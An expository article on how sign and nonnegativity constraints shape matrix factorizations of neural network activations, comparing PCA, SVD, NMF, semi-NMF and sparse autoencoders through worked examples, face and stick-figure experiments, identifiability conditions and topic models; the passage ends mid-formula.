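# Nonnegativity and sign constraints in decomposing neural network activations

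## What the signs in a matrix factorization do

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Each number is the activation of one unit for one input, and the activations of a layer form a vector. Studying the units one at a time often explains little, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such units polysemantic in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks. Researchers therefore rewrite a layer's activation vectors as sums of simpler patterns, hoping that each pattern stands for something a person can name.

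Methods that decompose activations into a sum of patterns differ in whether they allow subtraction. Principal component analysis (PCA), the singular value decomposition (SVD) and classical sparse coding can add or subtract patterns, while nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) and most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can only add them. A sign constraint is a rule about which numbers may be negative. Such constraints matter because the data alone do not determine which patterns to use.

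### Dictionary, codes and the freedom between them

Suppose someone runs a network on n inputs, records the d activations of one layer each time, and sets the resulting vectors side by side as the columns of a data matrix X. A factorization approximates this matrix as a product:

X ≈ DC

The matrix D is the dictionary. Each of its k columns is an atom, a pattern of activation across the d units. The matrix C holds the codes, the coefficients for how much of each atom goes into each data point. Most methods fit D and C so that the squared difference between X and DC is small.

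A good fit does not determine the atoms. As Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, point out, any invertible k-by-k matrix Q fits between the two factors:

DC = (DQ)(Q⁻¹C)

The atoms of the new dictionary DQ are mixtures of the old ones, and the new codes compensate so that the product is exactly the same. Some choices of Q are harmless because they only reorder the atoms or rescale them, for example by doubling one and halving its codes. But if the original atoms stood for "wheel" and "window", another Q yields "wheel plus half a window" and "window minus wheel", and both pairs fit equally well however much data there is. A factorization is identifiable when the data and the constraints together allow only one solution, up to order and scale.

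### How each method settles the choice

SVD requires orthogonal atoms and ranks them by how much of the data's squared size each accounts for. PCA is SVD applied after subtracting the data's mean, so it ranks atoms by variance. If no two directions account for equal amounts, the solution is unique except for the sign of each atom, because flipping the signs of an atom and its codes together leaves their product unchanged. Neither method restricts signs in the dictionary or the codes.

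NMF drops orthogonality and requires every entry of both D and C to be zero or more, which only makes sense if the data are nonnegative too. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Friedrich, 2019) reproduces the original argument for NMF, from a 1999 paper by Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung. PCA rebuilds a data point through "complex cancellations between positive and negative numbers", so an atom can contain things that appear nowhere in the data, because another atom will subtract them. In NMF nothing can cancel, so whatever an atom contributes stays in the sum. The constraint also rules out many choices of Q, since a Q with negative entries often, though not always, pushes some entry of the dictionary or the codes below zero. The conditions for a unique solution depend on where the zeros lie.

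Semi-NMF requires the codes to be nonnegative but allows negative numbers in the dictionary. A data point therefore can't contain a negative amount of an atom, though the atom itself may have negative entries. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced the method for data of mixed sign and motivated it from clustering. The k-means algorithm assigns each data point to one of k cluster centres. This can be written as a factorization in which the centres form the dictionary and each code vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Semi-NMF relaxes this by letting the codes take any nonnegative values.

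Sparse coding represents each data point with a few atoms from a dictionary, so most of the codes are zero. The dictionary may hold many more atoms than the data have dimensions. Mixing the atoms with an arbitrary Q would make the zero codes nonzero, so sparsity, too, removes much of the freedom. Classical sparse coding allows codes of either sign and solves a separate optimization problem for every data point, which is slow for the volumes of activations that language models produce.

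An SAE replaces this search with a small trained network. In the version of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) for the inner layers of a language model, an encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix, adds a bias and sets every negative result to zero. A linear decoder then rebuilds the activations from that code:

c = ReLU(Mₑx + b), x̂ = M_dᵀc

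ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so this code cannot be negative. Each entry of the code is a latent, and the matching row of M_d is its atom. Barez and colleagues give the usual training objective as the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the codes. With this penalty, the rescaling is no longer harmless, because training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the codes and lengthening all the atoms, without making anything sparser. Practitioners prevent this by fixing the length of each atom at one.

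| Method | Dictionary entries | Codes | What else narrows the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD, PCA | either sign | either sign | orthogonal atoms, ranked by size or variance |
| NMF | nonnegative | nonnegative | number of atoms |
| Semi-NMF | either sign | nonnegative | number of atoms; often an added sparsity penalty |
| Classical sparse coding | either sign | either sign | few nonzero codes |
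| SAE, most variants | either sign | nonnegative | few nonzero codes; a trained encoder |

Semi-NMF and an ordinary SAE impose the same sign constraints. If they find different features in the same network, the difference must come from the sparsity, the number of atoms, the encoder or the training.

### Subspaces and cones

When codes can take any value, the weighted sums of k independent atoms fill a k-dimensional subspace. Two atoms, for example, span a plane through the origin, and any other two independent directions in that plane span the same plane. This is the geometric meaning of the freedom to choose Q.

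Nonnegative codes restrict the subspace to a cone. With two atoms, the cone is the wedge between two rays, and the atoms are its edges. Rotating these edges changes which points lie inside the wedge, whereas a plane stays the same when its axes are rotated within it. Fu and colleagues describe NMF as a search for a cone that encloses all the data. (If the codes of each data point must also add up to one, the cone becomes a convex hull with the atoms as its corners.) However, a cone that is too wide encloses the data just as well. NMF limits how wide the cone can be by requiring the atoms' coordinates to be nonnegative too, but semi-NMF has no such limit because its atoms can have negative coordinates.

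Requiring only the codes to be nonnegative achieves little. Gillis and Kumar (2014) prove in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that any factorization AB with k atoms and codes of either sign can be given nonnegative codes by adding one atom and leaving the original k unchanged. The new atom is minus the sum of the others, so the k+1 atoms add up to zero. Adding the same amount to every code of a data point therefore leaves its reconstruction unchanged, and a large enough amount makes all the codes nonnegative. A more obvious method is to give each atom a mirror image, so that the dictionary becomes [A, −A] and the negative part of each code moves to the mirrored atom, but this takes 2k atoms.

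The extra atom is unnecessary if the data lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. Nonnegative data always do, apart from points at zero, and their best SVD approximation usually does too. In those cases a simple transformation of the SVD solves semi-NMF, so Gillis and Kumar write that "it is not clear what semi-NMF brings to the table" for nonnegative data. They suggest adding structure, such as sparse codes.

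Ding and colleagues factorized a 5-by-7 matrix of mixed signs with two atoms and measured an error of 0.27940 for SVD and 0.27944 for semi-NMF. The semi-NMF codes also matched the two clusters that k-means finds, and the paper concludes that semi-NMF improved interpretability with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the SVD codes printed in the paper all lie within one half-plane, which is exactly the condition under which semi-NMF can equal SVD. The sign constraint led to different axes in practically the same plane, and the error doesn't measure whether those axes are better.

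### A worked example

For example, a layer of three units could have activations built from two parts. One part activates the first two units, (1,1,0), and the other activates the last two, (0,1,1). The data are the two parts and their sum, (1,2,1).

SVD returns directions proportional to (1,2,1) and (1,0,−1), a sum and a difference. The sum direction accounts for nine tenths of the squared size of the data. NMF with two atoms returns the parts. Both rebuild the data perfectly, with these codes (the SVD atoms are left at their whole-number lengths for legibility):

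| Data point | Codes on (1,2,1) and (1,0,−1) | Codes on (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
| (0,1,1) | ½ and −½ | 0 and 1 |
| (1,2,1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

In the SVD codes, the second part is half the sum minus half the difference. The two terms cancel in the first unit, where one atom contributes ½ and the other subtracts ½. PCA does not give a definite answer, because the three points form an equilateral triangle after the mean is removed. Their variance is the same in every direction of their plane, so ranking by variance cannot choose among those directions.

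NMF has only one solution here. Any mixture of the parts has the form (a, a+b, b), which is nonnegative only when a and b both are. So no permissible atom lies outside the wedge between the parts, and any narrower wedge would exclude one of them. This uniqueness depends on the zeros in the parts. If both parts also activated every unit slightly, as in (1.1, 1.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.1, 1.1), the wedge could be slightly wider, and NMF would have other solutions.

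Semi-NMF does not give a unique solution here. The atoms (2,1,−1) and (−1,1,2) span a wider wedge and also rebuild all three points with nonnegative codes. The codes are ⅔ and ⅓ for the first part, ⅓ and ⅔ for the second, and 1 and 1 for the sum. The theorem of Gillis and Kumar gives an even odder solution, which keeps the two SVD atoms and adds minus their sum, (−2,−2,0). The second part then has the nonnegative codes 1, 0 and ½, but the dictionary still consists of a sum, a difference and an atom that resembles nothing in the data.

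Sparsity narrows the choice. Representing the three data points takes four nonzero codes with the parts, five with the SVD atoms and six with the wide wedge, so a preference for few nonzero codes favours the parts. But if the codes can be signed, the dictionary of (1,1,0) and (1,2,1) also takes only four, because it can write the second part as the sum minus the first. Requiring nonnegative codes rules out this dictionary by forbidding the subtraction.

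With a third atom, the sparsest solution gives (1,2,1) its own atom and needs only three nonzero codes. The usual SAE penalty, the sum of absolute codes, is also lower for this solution. With atoms of length one, it is about 2.45 for a dedicated atom and about 2.83 for building the sum from its parts. Sign constraints don't prevent this, because every number involved is nonnegative. Someone who compared a two-atom NMF with a three-atom SAE on these data might attribute the difference to the signs, when it comes from the dictionary width and the penalty.

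### Which activations are nonnegative

Whether plain NMF applies to a network depends on the layer. Units that end in a ReLU never output a negative number, so NMF can be applied directly to the layers of many convolutional networks. In most current language models, activations can be negative, which makes plain NMF unsuitable. Barez and colleagues write that classical NMF is unsuitable for neural network activations for this reason, but their claim is too broad because it doesn't hold for ReLU outputs.

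Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The activations of its neurons are the numbers that the second matrix multiplies. The original transformer used ReLU as the nonlinear function. Many later models use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU whose output falls to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs. Others use gated neurons, which multiply the output of a nonlinear function by a linear projection of the same input. The projection can have either sign, so large activations can be negative or positive. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional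 Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) uses semi-NMF for MLP activations because these often take both signs across architectures.

The other common target is the residual stream, the running vector to which every attention module and MLP adds its output. Its entries are sums of positive and negative contributions, so they can be negative. A function that acts on each neuron separately, such as ReLU, gives the individual axes of an MLP's inner layer a meaning, which Barez and colleagues call a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate its coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the computation. A rotation changes which entries of an atom are negative, so a rule that dictionary entries must be nonnegative would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. A rule about codes avoids this problem, because the rotation does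 not change how much of each atom is present.

One could shift the activations upward, or split each into a positive and a negative part, and then run NMF, but Barez and colleagues warn that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activations. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) decomposes the internal representations of models that handle images and text. Like Shafran and colleagues, it uses nonnegative codes and an unrestricted dictionary, and it adds a penalty that keeps the codes sparse.

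### Interpretable, faithful, artifact

A feature is interpretable if a person, or a model used in place of one, can describe what it responds to and the description holds for new inputs. Testing on new inputs matters because it is easy to come up with an explanation for any list of examples. Shafran and colleagues, for instance, have a language model describe what a feature's most strongly activating inputs have in common, then check whether the feature responds more to new sentences that fit the description than to neutral ones.

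A feature is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Researchers test this in several ways. They can measure how closely a factorization reconstructs the activations, or put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how much of its performance survives. They can also intervene on a feature, by deleting it or by adding its direction to the activations (steering), and observe how the output changes. The first two tests depend only on the reconstruction. Since DC and (DQ)(Q⁻¹C) are the same matrix for any invertible Q, both factorizations get the same results on these tests. The tests can therefore show that a dictionary has captured the right subspace, but not that it has the right atoms.

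Interventions can distinguish between atoms. In the worked example, deleting (0,1,1) from the sum leaves (1,1,0), an activation vector that the network produces, while deleting the difference atom from (1,1,0) leaves (½,1,½), which is half the sum. This is evidence for the parts, but only if later layers treat them as separate. If a unit in the next layer computes the first activation minus the third, its input weights lie exactly along (1,0,−1), the direction of the difference atom. That SVD atom, which looked like a by-product of orthogonality, then describes the computation better than either part does, although the parts would still be easier to name.

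An artifact is structure in the result that comes from the method and not from the network. The atom (−2,−2,0) above is one, since it exists only to keep the codes nonnegative. A sign constraint that does not suit the data can cause more damage. Fu and colleagues generated data from known factors and tested how well several methods recovered the codes. When the true dictionary was nonnegative and about a third of its entries were zero, plain NMF recovered the codes closely, with a mean squared error of at most 0.0014. When the true dictionary had entries of both signs, its error rose to between 0.26 and 0.35. A method that let the atoms take either sign and chose the dictionary whose atoms span the smallest volume recovered the codes almost exactly in both cases.

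Artifacts are harder to catch in a real network because there are no known factors to compare against. One warning sign is a feature that does not reappear when the training is repeated. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of an SAE's latents stay the same when only the random seed changes, though the frequent and semantically clear ones tend to be stable. A latent that appears in only some runs may be a real pattern if the network contains more patterns than the dictionary has room for. A stable feature may still be an artifact, because a method with a fixed bias produces the same error every time. For example, SVD returns a sum and a difference from the three points above on every run.

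## Faces and stick figures

The claim that nonnegativity yields parts rests mainly on photographs of faces. For the 1999 paper that made NMF popular, Lee and Seung turned 2,429 hand-aligned frontal photographs, each 19 by 19 pixels, into columns of 361 brightness values. They factorized the resulting matrix with PCA, vector quantization and NMF, using 49 atoms each time. Each atom is itself a small picture, so anyone can look at it and judge what it shows.

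### Three dictionaries of 49 pictures

PCA returned "eigenfaces" with positive and negative regions. Some look like distorted whole faces, and many have no obvious visual meaning. Vector quantization, which Lee and Seung ran with the k-means algorithm, returned 49 cluster centres, each a whole face. The NMF atoms were small patches showing several versions of mouths, noses and other features, in different places and shapes. Many entries of both the dictionary and the codes were zero, so each face used only some of the patches.

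Lee and Seung attributed the difference to the ban on subtraction. The comparison with PCA alone can't establish this, because PCA also requires orthogonal atoms. Vector quantization is evidence against a simple version of the claim, because it obeys both of NMF's sign constraints and still produces whole faces. Its cluster centres are averages of nonnegative images, so they are nonnegative, and its codes are zeros and ones. It produces whole faces because it allows only one atom per photograph.

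Local atoms don't require nonnegativity either. Lee and Seung also discussed independent component analysis (ICA), a relative of PCA that looks for statistically independent components. Making the codes independent gives atoms that are whole faces, while making the atoms independent gives local ones, but each face is then a combination of all the atoms in which many contributions cancel. Lee and Seung called sparseness in both the dictionary and the codes crucial, and did not claim that nonnegativity was sufficient. They did not expect NMF to find the parts of objects seen from very different viewpoints or with many moving joints.

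The evidence for "parts" was the pictures themselves. No raters judged them, and there was no test on new photographs. However, Fu and colleagues also obtained recognizable pieces of faces when they ran NMF with 49 atoms on 13,232 larger photographs of other faces, each 101 by 101 pixels.

The constraint itself was older. Paatero and Tapper had published positive matrix factorization in 1994, and chemists used it on measurements of light at different wavelengths to identify the substances in a set of samples. A sample cannot contain a negative amount of a substance, so in chemistry the constraint follows from a known fact about the sources, whereas for faces it is a guess about how they are put together. According to Fu and colleagues, the chemical work already included the conjecture that the method succeeded because its solution was unique under realistic conditions.

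### Updates that only multiply

Lee and Seung's algorithm is short enough to explain part of NMF's popularity. It starts from random positive matrices and alternates between improving the codes and improving the dictionary. For the squared error, the updates are:

C ← C ⊗ (DᵀX) ⊘ (DᵀDC)

D ← D ⊗ (XCᵀ) ⊘ (DCCᵀ)

The symbols ⊗ and ⊘ stand for entry-by-entry multiplication and division. The data are nonnegative and both factors start out positive, so each update multiplies a nonnegative number by a nonnegative ratio, which can shrink an entry towards zero but can't make it negative.

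The multiplicative rule for the codes is gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry. The gradient of half the squared error with respect to C is DᵀDC − DᵀX, and gradient descent subtracts a multiple of it from C. If that multiple is fixed, a large step can push an entry below zero. If the step sizes are instead C ⊘ (DᵀDC), the DᵀDC term cancels the old value of C and leaves the multiplicative rule. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, showed that these updates never increase the error.

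The face experiment used a slightly different rule, which comes from treating each pixel as a random count (a Poisson variable) whose mean is the reconstruction. For atom a and photograph j, it is:

C_aj ← C_aj Σᵢ D_ia X_ij / (DC)_ij

Each atom's pixels sum to one, so the sum is an average of the ratio of true to reconstructed brightness, weighted most heavily where the atom is bright. If the reconstruction is too dark there, the average exceeds one and the code grows. Lee and Seung reported similar atoms with the squared error, so the choice between the two objectives does not explain why the atoms are parts.

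Because the updates are multiplicative, an entry that is exactly zero stays zero, so the starting values must be positive. The error falls steadily, but the result may not be the best factorization, because the problem is convex in D alone and in C alone but not in both together. Different random starts can therefore lead to different factorizations.

### Faces that stay whole

In *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2001) applied NMF to another collection of faces, the ORL database, and obtained atoms that covered the whole face instead of parts, so they added a term to the objective that favours localized atoms. In *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, Hoyer (2004) repeated both this experiment and Lee and Seung's and got the same results, with parts on the CBCL faces that Lee and Seung had used and whole faces on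 ORL.

Li and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to alignment. An NMF atom is a pattern at fixed pixels, so an atom can represent a nose only if noses fall in roughly the same place in every photograph, and the ORL images are less well aligned than the CBCL images. This explanation is plausible, but Hoyer compared the databases without shifting the CBCL faces to see whether the parts would disappear.

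Hoyer's own remedy was to let the user set the sparseness. For a vector x with n entries, the measure is:

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

The sparsity measure equals one if a single entry is nonzero and zero if all entries have the same size. Rescaling the vector leaves it unchanged, which is useful because the scale of an atom is arbitrary. However, it does not count zeros. The vector (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59, while (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which has no zeros, scores 0.72. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) points out that the measure arguably captures skewness more than sparsity.

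The algorithm takes a gradient step and then replaces each constrained vector with the nearest nonnegative vector that has the required sparseness. A user can constrain the atoms, the codes, both or neither. A sparse atom has few bright pixels, while a sparse row of codes means that an atom contributes strongly to only a few images. Hoyer tried several settings:

| Data | Sparseness that Hoyer fixed | Resulting atoms |
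|---|---|---|
| CBCL faces | none | parts |
| CBCL faces | atoms at 0.8 | parts |
| CBCL faces | atoms at 0.2 | whole faces |
| CBCL faces | codes at 0.8 | whole faces, as in vector quantization |
| ORL faces | none | whole faces |
| ORL faces | atoms at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 | a shift from whole faces to parts |
| Patches of natural images | none | round blobs |
| Patches of natural images | codes at 0.85 | oriented edges and lines |

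Every row of this table has the same sign constraints, yet the atoms range from whole faces to small patches. On the CBCL faces, plain NMF produced atoms with an average sparseness slightly below 0.8, and setting the sparseness to 0.2 removed the parts. Sparse codes had the opposite effect to sparse atoms, because an atom that can be used in only a few photographs has to supply most of the face in each of them. Whether a sparser method finds parts therefore depends on which factor is sparse.

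Hoyer made the image patches nonnegative by filtering them and splitting the result into a positive and a negative channel, roughly as the retina does. Sparse codes then gave the oriented edge detectors that vision researchers regard as the best basic features for natural images. The localized method of Li and colleagues worked on the ORL faces, but according to Hoyer it did not find these edge detectors.

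Hoyer's ORL parts are arguably partly built in, because an atom with few bright pixels cannot show a whole face, whatever the data. But the sparseness measure ignores where pixels lie, and scattered dots would satisfy it as well as a compact nose would, so the grouping of bright pixels into patches comes from the photographs. Hoyer noted that the algorithm could easily handle sparse atoms with unrestricted signs, but all the reported runs are nonnegative. They show that sparseness can determine whether nonnegative atoms are parts or wholes, but not how much the sign constraint contributes at a given level of sparseness.

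### Stick figures with a torso

The true parts of a face photograph are unknown, so nobody can check whether NMF recovered them. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden avoided this problem by proving when NMF has a unique answer and then testing NMF on images whose parts they had drawn themselves.

Their argument also treats NMF as the search for a cone that contains the data and stays inside the nonnegative orthant, the region where no coordinate is negative. If every pixel of every image is at least slightly bright, the data stay away from the orthant's boundary. With one atom per pixel, the orthant itself is then a valid cone, and so is a slightly narrower one whose edges all tilt towards the centre. Uniqueness therefore depends on zeros in the data. Lee and Seung happened to create some when they scaled each photograph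 to a mean and a standard deviation of 0.25 and clipped it to the range from 0 to 1, which set any pixel more than one standard deviation below the mean to exactly zero. A zero pixel restricts the possible atoms, because every atom used to reconstruct that photograph must also be zero there.

Donoho and Stodden proved uniqueness for images that follow three rules:

- Each image is a nonnegative sum of parts, and each part can take one of several positions.
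- For each part in each position, some pixel lights up for that combination and no other.
- The collection contains every combination of positions.

Donoho and Stodden's test set, Swimmer, consists of stick figures with four limbs. Each limb can be in four positions, which gives 4⁴ = 256 images of 32 by 32 pixels. The correct dictionary has 16 atoms, one per limb and position. Lee and Seung's code found all 16, but several also contained a faint copy of the torso, a block of 12 pixels that appears in every image. The torso violates Donoho and Stodden's conditions because it never changes position. They described this violation as of small importance and called the faint copies "ghosts".

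The ghosts appear because every image contains exactly one position of each of the four limbs, so the torso can be divided among the limb atoms. If all 16 atoms include the torso at a quarter of its brightness, the four atoms used in any image add up to a complete torso. One limb's four atoms could instead contain the whole torso while the others contain none of it, or two limbs could split it 70 to 30. Any split that sums to one rebuilds all 256 images perfectly. Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, proved that Swimmer therefore has infinitely many exact factorizations, but only one if the torso is removed.

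So the ghosts are artifacts. Measuring reconstruction error would never reveal them, but an intervention would, because deleting a ghosted limb atom also dims the torso, which never varies with the limbs in the data. NMF would have the same problem with a network layer whose activations all contain the same constant offset.

In *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025), which used a 13-by-13-pixel version of Swimmer, adding a seventeenth atom did not separate the torso, which stayed spread over the limbs as it had with 16. The paper says an exact nonnegative factorization needs at least 17 atoms, but this cannot be right, since dividing the torso among the limbs gives an exact one with 16. *Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Linear Optimization* (2013) gives the correct minimum of 16. *Sum-of-norms regularized Nonnegative Matrix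 Factorization* (2024) started with 50 atoms, added a penalty on the codes, and obtained a separate torso and 16 clean limbs. The separation came from the penalty, not from nonnegativity or the number of atoms.

With unrestricted signs, 13 atoms are enough to rebuild Swimmer exactly: one for what all the figures share, and three per limb for the differences among its four positions. Nonnegativity requires three more atoms, but the atoms then look like limbs. This gap also causes trouble for some algorithms, such as the successive projection algorithm, which picks out one column of the matrix at a time and removes everything that lies in its direction. On Swimmer, nothing remains after 13 steps, so the algorithm never finds the other three limb positions.

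Pan and Doshi-Velez also found a gap in the original theorem, which holds only if each part has more than two positions. With two parts and two positions each, there are four images and four part-position pairs, so a dictionary of four atoms can contain either the pairs or the whole images.

### Separable and sufficiently scattered

The second of Donoho and Stodden's rules introduced the term "separability" to the NMF literature. A dictionary is separable if every atom has at least one pixel where it alone is nonzero. The definition applies to codes in the same way: they are separable if every atom has at least one data point that contains it and nothing else. Geometrically, separable codes mean that data points lie on every edge of the cone, so one can read the atoms directly off the data. (For text, such a private pixel becomes an anchor word, a word that occurs in only one topic.)

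If both the dictionary and the codes are separable, the factorization is unique. Real data seldom satisfy both conditions. In the Swimmer images, each limb has its own pixels, but no image shows a limb by itself, so the codes are not separable.

The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker than separability. Suppose there are three atoms and each data point's codes are rescaled to add up to one. Each data point then lies in a triangle whose corners represent the pure atoms. Separability requires a data point at each corner. The sufficiently scattered condition requires only that the shape spanned by the data points contain the circle that touches all three sides. It also includes a technical clause that excludes shapes containing the circle too tightly. With more atoms, the circle becomes a ball inside a higher-dimensional simplex. Without the rescaling, it becomes a round cone, called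 an ice-cream cone, that touches every face of the nonnegative orthant. The data points may all be mixtures, but enough of them must lie on the sides, where at least one atom is absent.

Most of the known results run in only one direction. A factorization that meets a sufficient condition is unique, but one that fails it may be unique anyway. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, review the main ones:

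| Condition | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Both factors separable | every atom has a pixel and a data point to itself | sufficient |
| Both factors sufficiently scattered | the rows of the dictionary and the codes both spread around the ice-cream cone | sufficient; NP-hard to check in general |
| No nested supports | no atom's nonzero pixels include all those of another atom, and likewise for the data points that use them | necessary; also sufficient with two atoms |

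The results on separable and sufficiently scattered factors assume that the number of atoms equals the rank of the data, which is the number of atoms SVD would need. Swimmer has 16 atoms but rank 13, so those results don't apply to it, and it depends on Donoho and Stodden's separate argument.

The necessary condition explains why the seventeenth atom did not help. A torso atom is active in every image, including all the images that use any given limb. A little torso can be added to a limb atom if the torso atom's code is reduced by the same amount whenever that limb position appears. The sum does not change and nothing becomes negative, so the dictionary of 16 limbs and a torso is one of infinitely many that produce the same images.

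Another reason these conditions are hard to use on real data is that they describe the true factors, which the decomposition is meant to find. No one can check them for the CBCL faces without first knowing the parts.

### Two exact answers to the same data

A small example shows what happens when the codes are too mixed. Take the parts (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) from the earlier worked example, but suppose that the data contain only two mixtures:

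(2,3,1) = 2·(1,1,0) + 1·(0,1,1)

(1,3,2) = 1·(1,1,0) + 2·(0,1,1)

The parts give an exact nonnegative factorization, and so do the two data vectors themselves when used as atoms with codes of 1 and 0. Infinitely many other exact nonnegative factorizations lie between these two. For example, the first atom can be (1, 1+s, s) for any s from 0 to ½, where s = 0 gives the part and s = ½ gives half of (2,3,1).

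With two atoms, the support condition determines whether NMF has only one solution. The parts meet it in the dictionary, since only (1,1,0) uses the first pixel and only (0,1,1) uses the third, but they fail it in the codes, because both data points use both parts. If the data vectors serve as atoms instead, the codes meet the condition but the dictionary fails it, because neither atom has a zero. In the earlier example, NMF had only one solution because each part also appeared alone in the data.

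Sparsity alone does not determine whether to use the parts or the data vectors as atoms. The parts have four nonzero dictionary entries and four nonzero codes, and the data vectors have six and two, so both total eight. Preferring sparse atoms favors the parts, while preferring sparse codes favors the data vectors. Hoyer's sparse codes similarly turned the CBCL atoms into whole faces.

Adding the data point (1,1,0) fixes one edge of the cone, because a narrower cone would leave out the new point and a wider one would include negative pixels. The other edge can still lie anywhere between (1,3,2) and (0,1,1), so only one atom is certain. Gillis and Rajkó call this partial identifiability. Chemists had long used the idea informally, for instance to establish the spectrum of one substance in a mixture when the others remained ambiguous. Gillis and Rajkó proved theorems about it, showed how one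 certain atom can help establish the next, and wrote an algorithm that checks a given factorization automatically. Proving individual atoms unique is a more realistic goal for most data than proving the whole dictionary unique, and it would also suit someone who wants to interpret only a few atoms.

### Choosing the tightest fit

More than one dictionary can still fit the data, so minimum-volume NMF selects the one whose atoms enclose the data most tightly. In the standard version, the codes of each data point sum to one, so the atoms are the corners of a simplex around the data. The method minimizes det(DᵀD), which is proportional to the squared volume spanned by the atoms and the origin.

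Without noise, this finds the true dictionary if the codes are sufficiently scattered and the atoms are linearly independent. It requires much less of the dictionary than plain NMF, which needs both factors to be scattered. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos, 2017) removed another restriction by making each atom's codes sum to one across the data, instead of each data point's codes across the atoms. Rescaling the atoms can always achieve this, so this adds no assumption about the data.

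None of these proofs requires the atoms to be nonnegative. They rely on nonnegative codes, the scatter of the data and the preference for a small volume. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, remark that "semi-NMF" would be a more accurate name than "NMF". Consistent with this, a minimum-volume method in the simulation by Fu and colleagues recovered the codes whether or not the dictionary had negative entries. An SAE has the same sign constraints, but the theorems require linearly independent atoms, so they do not cover the usual SAE, which has more atoms than dimensions.

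When the codes are not scattered enough, minimum-volume NMF can select the wrong dictionary because it prefers a tight fit. In the example with data vectors (2,3,1) and (1,3,2), the parts must be scaled to (3,3,0) and (0,3,3) for the codes to sum to one. The value of det(DᵀD) is then 243 for the parts and 27 for the data vectors, so minimum-volume NMF would return the data vectors as the dictionary, even if the parts had generated them.

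Noise makes the requirements stricter. For plain NMF, Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008), in *Theorems on Positive Data*, showed that adding noise to data with a unique factorization leads to a noisy estimate of that factorization. With minimum-volume NMF, if the codes are only just sufficiently scattered, arbitrarily little noise can move the best solution far from the true dictionary. Barbarino and colleagues proved that the method is robust if the data points span a somewhat larger ball, cut off where it would extend outside the simplex. The ball's size is adjustable, with the smallest giving the original condition and the largest giving full separability. The closer the data are to the original condition, the less noise the theorem tolerates. Within the permitted range, the bound on the error in the atoms grows with the square root of the noise, so reducing the noise a hundredfold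 reduces the bound only tenfold. For fully separable data, a second theorem gives a bound proportional to the noise.

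## Topics and word meanings in text

Factorizations are easier to judge on text than on photographs because each atom is a list of weighted words, and a reader can quickly tell whether the words belong together. Researchers have also compared signed and nonnegative factorizations of the same word counts by how readable the atoms are and how useful they are for other tasks.

### Words with negative weights

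Latent semantic analysis (LSA), a method from around 1990, starts from a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each document. Each entry counts how often the word occurs in the document, usually after a transformation that gives informative words more weight. SVD then factorizes the matrix, and the user keeps the leading directions. A tiny example has three words and two documents:

| Word | Document 1 | Document 2 |
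|---|---|---|
| soccer | 2 | 1 |
| win | 3 | 3 |
| senate | 1 | 2 |

These are the two mixtures from the end of the face example, with words in place of pixels. SVD returns directions proportional to (1,2,1) and (1,0,−1). Document 1 is 1.5 × (1,2,1) + 0.5 × (1,0,−1), and document 2 is 1.5 × (1,2,1) − 0.5 × (1,0,−1).

A word can't occur a negative number of times, so the −1 for "senate" means that documents with a positive code on the second direction contain the word less often than the first direction alone would predict. Document 1, for example, has it once instead of one and a half times. The sign is also arbitrary, because SVD could equally well return (−1,0,1) and flip the signs of the codes. The contrast between sport and politics is easy to see in this example, but with hundreds of orthogonal directions, a negative weight may reflect a real contrast or may only correct what other directions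 overpredict, and the weight alone doesn't distinguish the two.

### Topics as probabilities

Probabilistic topic models avoid negative weights by defining every weight as a probability. In probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA), a topic is a probability distribution over words, and a document is a mixture of topics:

P(word | document) = Σ P(word | topic) · P(topic | document)

In a probabilistic topic model, a word's probability in a document is the sum of contributions from each topic. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) adds a prior distribution over each document's topic proportions. To generate a document, it draws the topic proportions, then for each word draws a topic from those proportions and a word from that topic. A topic can give a word zero probability, but it can't subtract from what another topic contributes.

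PLSA is closely related to the Poisson version of NMF that Lee and Seung used on faces. That version minimizes

Σ [(DC)ᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ log (DC)ᵢⱼ]

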